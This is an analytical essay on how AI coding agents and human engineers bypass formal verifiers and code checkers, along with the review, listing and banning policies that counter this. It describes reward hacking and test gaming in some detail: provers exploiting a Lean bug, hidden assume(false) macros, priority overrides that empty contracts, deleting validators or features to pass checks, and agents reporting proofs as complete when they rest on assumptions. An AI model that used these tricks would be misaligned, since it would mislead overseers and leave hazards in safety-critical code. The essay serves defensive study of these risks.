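*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains how the warning could go missing. If a certain type error followed the `apply?`, older versions of Lean stopped processing the theorem before issuing the warning or passing the theorem to the kernel. Lean reported no errors, so an automatic evaluation counted the theorem as proved. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

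Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that relied on the bug, and print two of them. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote both in answer to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) found another suspicious proof when it ran the same model. That proof first tries two legitimate methods and falls back on `apply?` if they fail. It passed a text search for the placeholder `sorry` because the word did not appear in the source, but the placeholder did appear when the researchers had Lean list everything the proof depended on.

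According to the web page *deepseek prover v2 overview*, the small model solved 13 Putnam problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had missed, using unusual commands for the sizes of sets. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as the discovery of a skill, but these commands also appear in the two printed proofs, where they help to trigger the bug. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model may have learned the trick during reinforcement learning, while the large one did not.

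This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence consists of finished proofs, with no training records showing that the model earned rewards for `apply?`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further, writing that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". A handful of proofs from one model cannot support a claim about every loophole. They do show that a bug can inflate a published score before anyone notices, and a similar bug in GNATprove would be just as hard to see in its summary.

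### Bypasses in recent verification work

By 2026, researchers who have language models write proofs generally expect the models to try to bypass the proof checker, and they build checks to catch this. The bypasses in their examples take many forms.

The simplest escape hatch is to assume the postcondition. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example that a language model wrote for Verus. The function should report whether every number in a list is below a limit. It loops through the list and returns false if it finds a number that is too large. After the loop, it assumes that all the numbers are below the limit, which Verus accepts without proof.

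The assumption is true because the loop has just compared every number with the limit. Verus could have proved it if the model had written a loop invariant, a statement of what holds after each step. The program is therefore correct, but Verus has not verified it. Verus would also accept the same assumption after a faulty loop. To catch such cases, the researchers compare the program before and after the model's edits and look for added assumptions.

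A simple comparison of this kind can miss an assumption that the model has hidden inside other code. *TLA-Verus* (2026) lists one such cheating pattern, in which the model defines a macro (a short name that the compiler replaces with other code) that expands to `assume(false)`, then uses only the macro's name in the proof. *TLA-Verus* accepts a solution only if it passes two automatic checks, one for a changed task and one for a faked proof.

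A model can change what a contract means without editing it. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build whole collections of verified software in Lean, describes a cheat involving the ordering of decimal numbers. Lean lets a program define its own version of "less than" for a type and give it a priority. The cheat supplies an empty definition with a priority of 2,000, compared with about 1,000 for the standard one. Lean then uses the empty definition throughout the project, including in contracts the agent never touched. Comparing the contracts' text before and after would show no difference.

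*Vero* also rejects proofs that are less clearly cheating. In one group of 53 specifications, it rejected the proofs of 28 because the agent had checked a finite set of cases with a method that Lean permits but that bypasses the kernel. The statements were true, so a high rejection rate is not by itself evidence of false results. Whether the method counts as cheating depends on what the task required.

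## Whether an optimizer would use these routes more than engineers do

Engineers bypass checkers too. A human maintainer broke Debian's random numbers while trying to quiet Valgrind, and nobody had trained him on Valgrind's verdicts. Examples of AI agents doing similar things therefore don't show that agents do them more often. The argument that an optimizer would bypass checkers more than engineers do has five premises:

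1. Some code passes the checker and keeps the hazard.
2. The generator can find such code.
3. On some tasks, this code is cheaper to produce than a sound fix.
4. The bypass and the sound fix earn the same score.
5. Nothing else restrains the generator as liability, reputation and colleagues restrain an engineer.

An engineer with a deadline can also meet the first four conditions if her manager looks only at the number of unproved checks. These conditions explain why anyone would use a bypass. For an optimizer to use it more than an engineer does, it must also have weaker restraints or be shaped by a process that favours passing code more strongly than a deadline does.

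### Whether there is a bypass to find

For some procedures, no bypass exists. If `Select_Gain` has its complete postcondition, nobody may change the contract, and the project allows no exemptions, GNATprove accepts only code that handles all 256 bytes correctly, unless the tool has a defect. But few whole programs meet these conditions, because complete contracts take a lot of work to write and most control programs need some excluded or imported code.

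A model could learn SPARK's escape hatches even though there is far less public SPARK code than Python or JavaScript, because AdaCore's manuals describe them all. Philipp's agents used both assumptions and exclusions. A rewrite such as `Raw mod 16` requires no knowledge of SPARK.

### What a shortcut saves

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave AI coding agents 25 pull requests (changes proposed for review) from ten open-source projects. Wynter had planted 31 violations of project rules in them, such as a forbidden dependency between two parts of a program. Many were in files that the pull request had added, so an agent could remove a violation by deleting the file along with the feature it contained.

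Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times under each of three conditions. In one, they had no checker and only an instruction to review the change and fix any problems. In another, a commercial checker reported each violation with its location and the goal of the repair. In the last, the checker also reported deleted files. The table shows how many of the 125 runs ended with the violation gone and the feature removed:

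| Model | No checker | Checker reports violations | Checker also reports deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

When the checker reported deletions, the agents mostly kept the feature and rewrote the code, which raised the cost per change by 13% to 42%. Deleting the feature was therefore cheaper, at least for these tasks. Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, the agents had no compiler, and no human engineers did the same tasks for comparison.

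Deleting a feature also removes its hazard, so it is not quite the kind of bypass that matters most for safety. In 21 repairs of Python code, the experiment's agent took a shortcut closer to that kind. It kept the file but deleted the validator that the pull request had added to test incoming data. This satisfied a rule about which parts of the program may import which others, but no other code applied the test. The equivalent in `Select_Gain` would be to delete the range test because it used a forbidden import.

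An agent may also have less reason than an engineer to use these routes, because it is cheap to run. An engineer who needs two more days to finish a proof has a strong reason to write an assumption instead, whereas an agent might need only another twenty minutes and doesn't get bored. If the team can afford to let the agent continue, writing the assumption saves little.

This reply works only for proofs that the agent would eventually complete. If the agent cannot find a sound solution, more time doesn't help, and a bypass may be the only way to pass. Helff and colleagues observed most shortcuts on the harder puzzles.

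### What the score counts

A designer can give bypasses a lower score. Tan subtracted half a point for a changed contract or an escape hatch, and Wynter's checker lowered the score by reporting deletions. Both scores then distinguished the listed bypasses from honest work.

In one run, the small model emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the deletion check did not cover. The check also missed the deleted validators. GNATprove's summary table has similar gaps for assumptions and excluded bodies.

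A team can act as an optimizer without training anything, by choosing the model with the best score. In the runs without a checker, the large model removed the violation in 80% of attempts and the medium model in 72%, so a team that looked only at these figures would choose the large model. But the large model more often removed the violation by deleting the feature. When Wynter counted only repairs that kept the feature, the medium model was slightly ahead, with 47% against 45%.

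### What restrains an engineer and what restrains a generator

An engineer who signs a MISRA deviation may have to explain it after an accident, and she could lose her job or her reputation. Colleagues will also read her code. A model has no career to protect, but it still faces some restraint because people answer for the code it writes and often check it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they supervise coding agents, and half of them required additional human review for high-risk changes. Reviewers also seem to spend more effort on agents' work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

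Instructions are another restraint, but an unreliable one. In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but helped much less on larger projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by agents and found that the agents ignored explicit logging instructions 67% of the time. Agents may follow safety instructions more closely, since logging is a minor matter for most users, but a written rule against assumptions does not guarantee compliance.

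Reviewers also need to know what the agent did. Outright misreporting seems rare. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that strongly disagreed with the code, for example by claiming changes the agent had not made. That figure doesn't measure how often agents mention their exceptions. An agent could write "Proved the index check" when the proof rests on `pragma Assume`, and Philipp's agent reported success in such a case.

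Human restraints also fail. Debian's maintainer asked other developers about his edit, and that check failed. A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, namely that an engineer has her own reasons to avoid a dangerous shortcut even if nobody checks, while a model's restraint depends on how its developer trained it and on the people who review its work.

### Training on the verdict, working under it, and keeping the first pass

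The argument applies differently depending on what happens to the checker's verdict:

| Arrangement | What the verdict changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains the model on this checker's verdicts | The model's behaviour on all later tasks | Tan's model, which returned 0 to satisfy a weak contract |
| A general model works under the checker | The model's next edit | Philipp's agents, which received GNATprove's messages |
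| A program generates many attempts and keeps the first that passes | Which attempt the user gets | A script that requests new code until GNATprove reports no unproved checks |

The argument that a model would bypass the checks more often than engineers do is strongest when a developer trains the model on the checker's verdict. Every undetected bypass is then rewarded, and training makes similar code more likely, as Helff and colleagues showed in a controlled comparison.

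A general model that is only used with GNATprove, not trained with it, has never been rewarded for passing its checks. If the model tends to bypass checkers, it must have learned to do so elsewhere, perhaps in training on other tests. More pressure from a checker need not strengthen this tendency. In Wynter's experiment, the large model removed the feature 44 times with no checker, but only 17 times when the checker reported violations without mentioning deletions. This is probably because each report gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, while the unaided agent had only a broad instruction. GNATprove's "array index check might fail" gives a location but no goal, so it might help less.

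A search that keeps the first passing output can deliver many bypasses even if the model rarely writes them and never learns from the results. The formula for one round of imitation also gives the probability that the first passing output is a bypass, although the model here doesn't change. As before, b is the share of attempts that are bypasses and s is the probability that an honest attempt passes. If b is 1%, the results are:

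| Honest attempts that pass (s) | Chance that the first pass is a bypass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 67% |

An engineer who tries one edit after another until the message disappears is doing the same search more slowly. But she usually knows what each edit does and can stop when one looks wrong, while an automatic search uses only the tool's verdict.

The formula also supports the optimistic argument that better models should need fewer exceptions. If a better model raises s from 5% to 50% on the same tasks, the share of bypasses among first passes falls from 17% to 2%. But teams tend to give better models harder work, which lowers s again, and a better model may also have a larger b. In Wynter's results, the largest model deleted the most features when it worked alone but none when the checker reported deletions. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing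 to take large actions, but did not test this.

### How often engineers silence a checker

Researchers have not counted exceptions in a representative sample of SPARK or MISRA C projects. The best figures on human behaviour come from ordinary software, where developers can suppress a static analyser's warning with a comment or a line in a configuration file.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, examined 46 popular Python projects totalling about 6.7 million lines of code. They found 7,357 suppressions, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. The counts varied widely, from none in 14 projects to 3,200 in one. Over a third of the suppressions concerned conventions such as naming. About 10% concerned run-time errors and bugs, or roughly 0.1 per 1,000 lines.

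Hu and colleagues sorted 459 warning suppressions by reason. In 34.4% the warning was a false positive, and in 26.8% the developer accepted that the warning was correct but chose not to act on it. More than half of the cases came from student projects, in which students had to fix every warning unless they could justify leaving it. Among the 206 cases from the Python projects, 31% were false positives and 49% were decisions to leave a correct warning. Most of those decisions concerned coding conventions, but in 26 cases the developers judged the fix too much work for its importance.

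Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, studied 1,425 Java projects that used the analyser FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. Only 168 of the projects suppressed warnings in configuration files, and 91 did so with annotations in the code. The researchers examined a sample of each kind and found far fewer false positives:

| Reason | Hu and colleagues, 459 cases | Liargkovas and colleagues, 368 in configuration files | Liargkovas and colleagues, 340 in code |
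|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 34% | 5% | 4% |
| The tool's assumptions did not fit the code | Not a separate category | 40% | 34% |
| Developers left a correct warning unfixed | 27% | 27% | 34% |

The large gap in the first row may be mostly due to different definitions of a false positive. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings that matched the tool's pattern but made no sense for the code. Adding these to the false positives gives totals of 45% and 38%, much closer to the 34% in the other study. The remaining suppressions covered tests, generated files, third-party code and similar cases.

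Both studies suggest that about a quarter to a third of suppressions hide a warning that the developers could have fixed. Comparing a generator with engineers is therefore not a strict test. Safety-critical teams may be stricter, because MISRA requires a documented deviation, whereas these projects required only a comment.

Suppressions also tend to stay in the code after they stop being needed. In ten of the Python projects, Hu and colleagues found that 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning. Others hid more than developers had intended. One comment at the top of a file originally suppressed three warnings, and later suppressed 56 unrelated ones as well.

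Both studies count only recorded exceptions. They don't count rewrites such as a dummy initial value, an empty default branch or a `mod 16`, because these produce no warning to suppress. Nobody knows how often engineers make such rewrites, so even an exact count of an agent's rewrites couldn't be compared with a human figure.

### Agents and TypeScript's `any`

The closest direct comparison between agents and people concerns TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The TypeScript compiler reports an error if a program uses a value in a way its type does not allow. A programmer can turn off this checking for a value by giving it the type `any`, so `any` is an escape hatch.

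In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) started with 33,596 pull requests by five AI agents and 5,080 by people. They used a text search and then a language model to select changes that involved types, which left 545 by agents and 269 by people. On average, an agent's pull request added `any` 2.16 times, nine times as often as a person's (0.24).

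This ratio is per pull request. Lee and colleagues give no figure per line of code or per type declaration, so part of the difference could come from agents writing more typed code in each change. The agents' pull requests used between 5.5 and 6.7 different advanced type features on average, compared with 2.7 in the human ones, which suggests that they did. This roughly twofold difference seems unlikely to explain the whole ratio, but the number of different features is only a rough measure of how much typed code a change contains.

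The averages may also depend on a few extreme cases. The difference between the means is about a third of a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 for a mean of about 2. Many agent pull requests must therefore have added few or no uses of `any`, while some added many. Results also differed by agent, with GitHub Copilot removing more uses of `any` than it added and Cursor adding about 2.5 for every one it removed.

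Agents and people may have worked on different tasks, and some users may have asked for quick code without strict types. We also don't know how many of the added `any` types silenced a compiler error. A programmer can write `any` from the start out of habit, and a model can copy that habit from public code. Lee and colleagues conclude that current agents prioritize successful compilation over type safety, which is plausible, but the counts can't establish why agents add `any`.

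They also found that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, 1.8 times as many. This seems to suggest that reviewers don't mind the extra `any` types. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and only 2.6% of the human ones, so about 72% of the human pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Neither | Accepted, as a share of those decided |
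|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 45.8% | 42.6% | 11.6% | 52% |
| People | 25.3% | 2.6% | 72.1% | 91% |

Among pull requests that were accepted or rejected, people's were accepted far more often than agents'. But a rejection is weak evidence of low quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes by agents and found that the most common reason, at 17.3%, was long inactivity on the pull request.

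TypeScript differs greatly from safety-critical Ada or C. A developer can write `any` without giving a reason or getting approval, while a MISRA deviation requires both. Mistakes have different consequences too, because a TypeScript program runs as JavaScript, where a value of the wrong type typically causes an exception or a strange result, and an index outside an array does not read memory beyond it. Models' training data also contains far more TypeScript, including careless code, than SPARK. The study supports the idea that agents readily use a convenient escape hatch when nobody has restricted it, but the factor of nine should not be applied to `pragma Assume`.

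### Bug rates in merged code

If agents often left hazards in their code, one might expect that code to cause more bugs than people's code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects and matched by project and period. The researchers divided the time between an agent's first and last pull request in a project into four equal parts. In each part, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and even there it was very small.

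This is evidence against the view that agents' code is generally worse, but it is weaker evidence about bypasses. The researchers looked for commits (saved changes) whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "bug", then used the SZZ algorithm to trace the corrected lines back to the commits that introduced them. In an earlier evaluation, this version of SZZ had a precision of 0.39, meaning that about six in ten of the commits it identified had not introduced the bug. Such errors affect both groups and tend to make their rates look more alike than they are.

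The comparison also covers only code that reviewers had accepted, so its results reflect the reviewers' decisions as well as the agents' work. The study did not match the two groups by type of task, and agents often worked on documentation, dependencies and tests, where a change is less likely to break the program.

A bypass may not appear in bug data for years. If an agent replaced the range test in `Select_Gain` with `mod 16`, nobody would record a bug until a sensor failed and someone traced the consequences to that line. Agents could therefore use `any` more often than people and still have a lower rate of recorded bugs, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

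Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also provide a check on the acceptance figures for TypeScript. They excluded pull requests that were still open and found that projects merged about 85% of the human ones, which is much closer to the 91% for decided TypeScript pull requests than to 25.3%.

### Suppressions inserted on purpose

Careful work can also produce many exceptions. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system in which agents add type checking to old JavaScript programs. The agents try to resolve each type error by adding or correcting type information. If they can't do so without changing what the program does, they insert a comment that suppresses the error. When the error reveals a real bug, the comment marks it for human review. After every edit, the system compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent if the program's behaviour could have changed.

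Pohle tested the system on two industrial programs with 81,000 lines and 633 type errors. On average, the agents inserted 409 suppressions, of which 383 were necessary and 26 avoidable. In the avoidable cases, the agents had often suppressed an error in several places instead of correcting its single source. The work took 20 minutes and cost $25, while an experienced developer had previously needed a full day.

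This comes to about five suppressions per 1,000 lines, more than four times the human rate in the Python projects. Yet most of these suppressions were the right choice. The code had been written years earlier without types, and the agents had been told not to change its behaviour, so they recorded the existing problems and left a person to decide how to handle them. A generator that changed the program to eliminate all 633 errors would have needed no suppressions, but it might have introduced new faults.

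To tell whether agents bypass checkers more than people do, one therefore has to know how many exceptions each made, how many were necessary, and whether the code still contains the hazard. Pohle's 26 avoidable suppressions, about 6% of the total, are closer to the right measure, but there is no matching figure for the developer.

### Rate and volume

Even if agents and engineers add exceptions at the same rate per line of code, agents can add many more in a week because they can write more code. Suppose both add two exceptions per 1,000 lines. An engineer who writes 500 lines a week adds one exception, and an agent that writes 20,000 adds 40. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check whether an exception is justified, checking the engineer's one exception takes 15 minutes a week and checking the agent's 40 takes ten hours.

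| | Lines per week | Exceptions per 1,000 lines | Exceptions per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 500 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent at the same rate | 20,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Agent at a quarter of the rate | 20,000 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Agent that adds no more than the engineer | 20,000 | 0.05 | 1 |

In this illustration, an agent can be much more careful than an engineer and still give reviewers more to do. But at the common rate of two exceptions per 1,000 lines, a finished program of 100,000 lines would contain 200 exceptions whether the engineer wrote it in about four years or the agent wrote it in five weeks. The agent's version is more dangerous only if reviewers have less time for each exception, or if the team uses the extra speed to write a larger program.

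*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human reviewers will inevitably run out of time as code generation speeds up and their reviewing does not, and it proposes that coding agents take over the inspection. It is a position paper and does not measure how many hazards human or AI reviewers catch. In the review conversations covered by *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people, though a correct suggestion can still go unused.

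Large changes also make a single exception harder to notice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that 56% of developers said they inspect the changed lines when they review an agent's code. A reviewer who has 20,000 changed lines to read in a week has to spot a line such as `pragma Assume (Raw <= 15)` among 4,000 each working day.

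## Permitting, listing and forbidding exceptions

A reviewer reading thousands of changed lines needs help finding the few that matter. A team can require an approved reason for every exception, have its tools list the exceptions, or forbid them. These measures all depend on recognising exceptions, so they work much better against escape hatches than against rewrites and weak contracts.

### What a MISRA deviation has to justify

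MISRA requires a record for each deviation. The record names the guideline, describes when the violation is acceptable, and gives the reason, the technical background and any precautions. Reviewers must also be able to find every place in the code where the deviation applies.

A designated technical authority has to approve it. Convenience is not a sufficient reason, and a project may not deviate where a reasonable alternative would comply. MISRA accepts four kinds of reason:

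- The violation improves another quality of the code, such as speed, and safety and security do not suffer.
- The program needs a compiler extension to reach the hardware.
- Code from outside the project breaks a guideline only in combination with the project's own code.
- Nobody wrote the outside code to comply, and the team can show that the violation does no harm.

Failing to satisfy the checker is not on this list. If an agent suppressed a message because its attempted fixes failed, the authority should refuse the deviation. But a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any exception, so a well-written record is weak evidence that anyone investigated.

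A project can also limit which guidelines allow deviations. At the start, customer and supplier agree on a plan that can make guidelines stricter. They may disapply advisory guidelines but may not relax required ones. Writing in *MISRA*, Banks (2025), who chairs the MISRA C working group, counts 223 guidelines in MISRA C:2025, slightly fewer than the tool vendors do. Of these, 22 are mandatory, 153 are required, 47 are advisory, and one does not apply by default.

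Stricter categories can close some workarounds for pointer casts. If a project makes Rule 11.5 required, a cast through a `void` pointer needs a deviation. MISRA itself has changed Rule 11.4, which covers casts through an integer, from advisory to required, according to *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau, 2025).

Many deviations follow a familiar pattern, so MISRA lets projects describe the pattern once in a deviation permit, with conditions for its use. In *MISRA C:2012 permits*, Ward (2021) announced a set of permits that covers hardware access and automatically generated code. If an agent adds 40 exceptions a week, permits save a lot of writing, but someone still has to check that each exception meets its permit's conditions.

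### A model record that overlooks an overflow

MISRA's guide includes an example of a completed deviation record. A vehicle's software multiplies two unsigned 16-bit numbers and stores the result in 32 bits. Rule 10.6 requires the program to convert the numbers to 32 bits first:

```c
prod = (uint32_t)qty * (uint32_t)time_step;   /* complies */
prod = qty * time_step;                       /* deviates */
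```

With the conversions, the project's compiler calls a library routine that can take 100 clock cycles, instead of using an instruction that takes one. The slow version would put the vehicle's emissions target at risk, which could cost more than $10 million. The engineers considered a faster clock, another processor, another compiler and a new library routine, and explained why they rejected each. The engineering director approved the deviation about four weeks after the team leader raised it.

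The record also states that the two versions are functionally identical and that the deviation has no consequences. This is wrong under the rules of C. An `int` has 32 bits on this compiler, so the second version converts both numbers to signed `int` before multiplying them. The largest value a signed `int` can hold is 2,147,483,647, but 50,000 × 50,000 is 2,500,000,000, so the multiplication overflows, which is undefined behaviour. The first version, with the explicit conversions, gives the right result.

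The processor's multiply instruction probably produces the right bits anyway, but the engineers neither limited the inputs nor justified relying on the compiler for this. A hazard can therefore remain despite two signatures and a careful comparison of alternatives. The record does, however, let an outsider read the argument and find the mistake.

### Code from models and code from language models

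MISRA relaxes some guidelines for automatically generated code, but these provisions concern a different kind of generator from a language model. MISRA (2025) defines an automatic code generator as a tool that translates a model, meaning an executable diagram of a control system, into source code. It compares this process to compilation and does not mention language models.

The reasons for the relaxations do not apply to code written by language models either, because people do read and edit it. In *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Flaherty quotes Perforce's director of compliance describing autogenerated code as code that no human ever reads or modifies. A rule against confusing the letter l with the digit 1 has no purpose in such code. MathWorks' *Use generated code requirements (-misra-c-2023-agc-mode)* describes a checker option that moves rules between categories for autogenerated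 code, including a category called "readability", but does not add or remove any rules.

Generating code from a model also allows a strong check on the code. ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the model and the generated code on the same test cases and compare the results. An English prompt cannot be executed, so code generated from one cannot be tested this way.

Rozenau writes that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code, and that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory for it. This is a vendor's summary, though Rozenau's employer, Parasoft, has a member in the MISRA C working group. MISRA lists several publications on model-based generators but none on language models. In its user guide, AdaCore tells users to review every justification and does not distinguish between human and machine authors.

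A supplier might also try to classify an agent's output as adopted code, MISRA's term for code from outside the project. Adopted code includes libraries, drivers, code from older projects and the output of modelling tools. A team may apply a less strict plan to adopted code because it often cannot change that code. This reason does not apply to code an agent writes for the project, since the team can edit it or ask for another version. On a plain reading of MISRA's definitions, the agent's output is the project's own code and the full plan applies.

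### NVIDIA's rules for unproved SPARK code

When a proof fails, NVIDIA tells developers to help the prover first, for example by allowing more proof steps, adding assertions or simplifying the code. They may assume the condition, justify the message or skip the proof only if that is not enough and GNATprove has found no counterexample that shows the code to be wrong. They have to explain why each assumption is true and why GNATprove cannot prove it. Each justification gets an identifier so that reviewers can find it.

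When developers exclude a body, they write a comment explaining why it cannot be in SPARK. If they exclude a whole package body, they also explain why excluding individual subprograms would not be enough. At the two highest of ISO 26262's four integrity levels, anyone who turns off a run-time check in excluded code has to write a replacement by hand.

GNATprove might give 16 as a counterexample to the assumption in `Select_Gain` that `Raw` is at most 15. The developer would then have to show that the sensor cannot send 16, perhaps with a circuit diagram. NVIDIA's process also tests programs with assumptions enabled as run-time checks, so a test that sends 200 would expose the error.

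The process is less strict about contracts. NVIDIA lists weakening a postcondition among the ordinary ways to complete a proof, if the new one is still sufficient for all callers, and requires no justification. Suppose a developer removes the part about `Fault` from the postcondition of `Select_Gain`. If the callers' proofs cover only run-time errors, they may not depend on that part, in which case GNATprove reports nothing, even though the controller still needs the fault report.

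Other reviews might catch the change. NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* require someone other than the author to review every fragment of a unit. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* add that another developer and a project or safety manager evaluate each change. A team that uses coding agents has to decide who counts as the author. If the team lets a second copy of the same model review the code, both copies may misread the data sheet in the same way.

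### What the tools list

Only justified and unproved checks stand out in GNATprove's summary table. The `--assumptions` switch adds some of the missing information. For the excluded function `To_Index`, GNATprove can list three things that someone else has to verify: that the function uses no data beyond what its declaration allows, raises no run-time error, and returns a result between 0 and 15. AdaCore notes that the list also covers analysed subprograms with unproved checks.

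Other verifiers have similar features:

| Verifier | Ways to add unproved facts | Ways to find or reject them |
|---|---|---|
| GNATprove | `pragma Assume`, excluded bodies, imported functions | `--assumptions` for called subprograms, and a text search |
| Verus | `assume`, functions marked `external_body` | A text search, or the option `--no-cheating`, which rejects them |
| Dafny | `assume`, axioms, external methods | The command `dafny audit` |
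| Lean | Axioms, the placeholder `sorry` | The command `#print axioms` |

Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* describes a division much like SPARK's. Verus ignores a function marked `external` and rejects any call to it from verified code. Developers therefore usually call such a function from one marked `external_body`, whose contract Verus assumes.

Lean's command is particularly useful because it follows dependencies. If a helper theorem contains a placeholder, the placeholder also appears in the list for the final theorem. A text search can locate an assumption but can't show which proofs rely on it.

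### Why rewrites and weak contracts are on no list

These lists record what a tool accepted without checking. GNATprove proves the index check in `Gains (Raw mod 16)` without any assumption, so there is nothing to list.

A requirement missing from a contract never becomes a proof obligation, so no list of exceptions can show it. Similarly, in Lean, a theorem that 1 equals 1 depends on no axioms, so its axiom list is empty even though the theorem is trivial.

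MISRA's records have the same gap, because a programmer who edits the code until a message disappears does not have to record anything. At the end of the project, the compliance summary can list the guideline as "compliant", even if a cast to `void` makes the program ignore a stuck valve.

A list of changes can reveal problems that a list of exceptions misses. A script that reports every changed contract would show the reviewer that `Fault` had disappeared from a postcondition. The `mod 16` would also appear among the changes, but only as an ordinary line of arithmetic.

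### Bans and their exemptions

Ada's `pragma Restrictions` makes the compiler reject programs that use a particular feature. This line blocks the conversion `As_Index`:

```ada
pragma Restrictions (No_Dependence => Ada.Unchecked_Conversion);
```

It does not block the overlay of two four-bit fields, which reinterprets the same byte without that library unit. The team would need another restriction for address clauses.

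GNATcheck, AdaCore's tool for enforcing coding standards, can check such restrictions and also forbid individual pragmas, including `Assume`. NVIDIA uses GNATcheck to make some of GNATprove's assumptions unnecessary. For example, GNATprove assumes that the compiler and hardware follow the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic. NVIDIA forbids floating-point numbers, so reviewers do not have to verify this. Some programs would be much harder to write under this ban. Ariane 5's reference system stored the horizontal bias as a floating-point number, so its engineers would have had to use another format.

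GNATcheck also lets a developer switch off a rule for part of a file by writing `pragma Annotate (GNATcheck, Exempt_On, ...)`. NVIDIA's checklists cover these exemptions too. But if an agent can write this pragma and the build accepts it, the agent can break the rule as long as it gives a reason.

Some of the uses that a ban blocks have easy substitutes, but others, such as using a network socket, do not. For example, a program can read a negative temperature without an unchecked conversion by subtracting 65,536 from any 16-bit reading of 32,768 or more, which turns 65,526 into −10.

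A sensible compromise is to keep all excluded code in a few driver packages that people write and the agent cannot edit, and to make the build fail if an exclusion appears anywhere else. This would have allowed the exclusions that Philipp's project needed without relying on the wording of a skill file to prevent others.

### Locked contracts and build settings

GNAT projects normally keep a package's specification and body in separate files. A team can let the agent edit only the bodies, so that it cannot weaken the contracts in the specifications.

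The lock must also cover everything a contract refers to. The complete postcondition of `Select_Gain`, for example, treats a byte as valid if it is in `Table_Index`. If the agent can edit that type, it can widen the range to `0 .. 255` and add 240 invented gains to the table. Byte 200 then counts as a valid reading and GNATprove proves every check, even though the contract's text has not changed. An agent that can edit `Safe_Gain` could replace the harmless value with a dangerous one.

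Build settings need the same protection, because they can exclude files from analysis or disable postconditions. NVIDIA takes all compiler switches from the project file, prohibits GNATprove switches that would override its target settings, and has developers record the exact build command with its output.

The team should also run GNATprove rather than rely on the agent's report. AdaCore lets users store proof results and recheck them later with the `--replay` switch, which a customer could also use. A replay confirms the proofs but not the assumptions behind them.

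An agent that finds that a locked contract contradicts the data sheet cannot correct the contract, so it needs a way to stop and report the problem. Locking also does not strengthen a weak contract. Tan's model returned 0 for Cowbell Packing without changing the contract.

### When a ban moves the problem

After Philipp banned `pragma Assume`, the agent used exclusions instead, which a text search can still find. If exclusions had been impossible too, the agent might have found a sound solution, given up, or used a rewrite that no tool can identify.

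Suppose that, in a batch of code, ten bypasses pass the checker. Nine are visible escape hatches and one is a rewrite such as `mod 16`. Let c be the share of the visible ones that reviewers catch, and d the share that would turn into invisible rewrites under a ban:

| Policy | Bypasses that nobody notices |
|---|---|
| List the escape hatches and review them | 1 + 9 × (1 − c) |
| Forbid the escape hatches | 1 + 9 × d |

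The ban is better if d is less than 1 − c, the share that reviewers miss. If they miss three of the nine, a ban helps as long as it turns fewer than three into rewrites. Nobody has measured c or d for SPARK. d could rise while the generator is in training, because every rewrite that passes earns a reward. A ban is therefore much safer when combined with a contract or a test that rewrites cannot pass.

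### Checks that do not share the generator's mistakes

Official test cases and a connection to OpenSSH revealed two of the faults in Philipp's project. The test cases and OpenSSH existed before the agent wrote any code, so its misunderstandings could not influence them. Most control software has neither official test cases nor a second implementation, so the team has to create its own.

For `Select_Gain`, a colleague could use the data sheet to write down the expected result for each of the 256 byte values. The versions with `mod 16` and with clamping would both fail on 240 of them, because they report no fault. When there are too many inputs to list, a contract can cover them all if its writer works from the requirements and has not seen the code. The team could also build an executable model and use back-to-back testing, as engineers do with model-based generators.

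More checks do not help if they share a mistake. Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as the active one and failed for the same reason. Two language models may misread the same ambiguous sentence, and two people who use the same wrong data sheet will get the same wrong answer.

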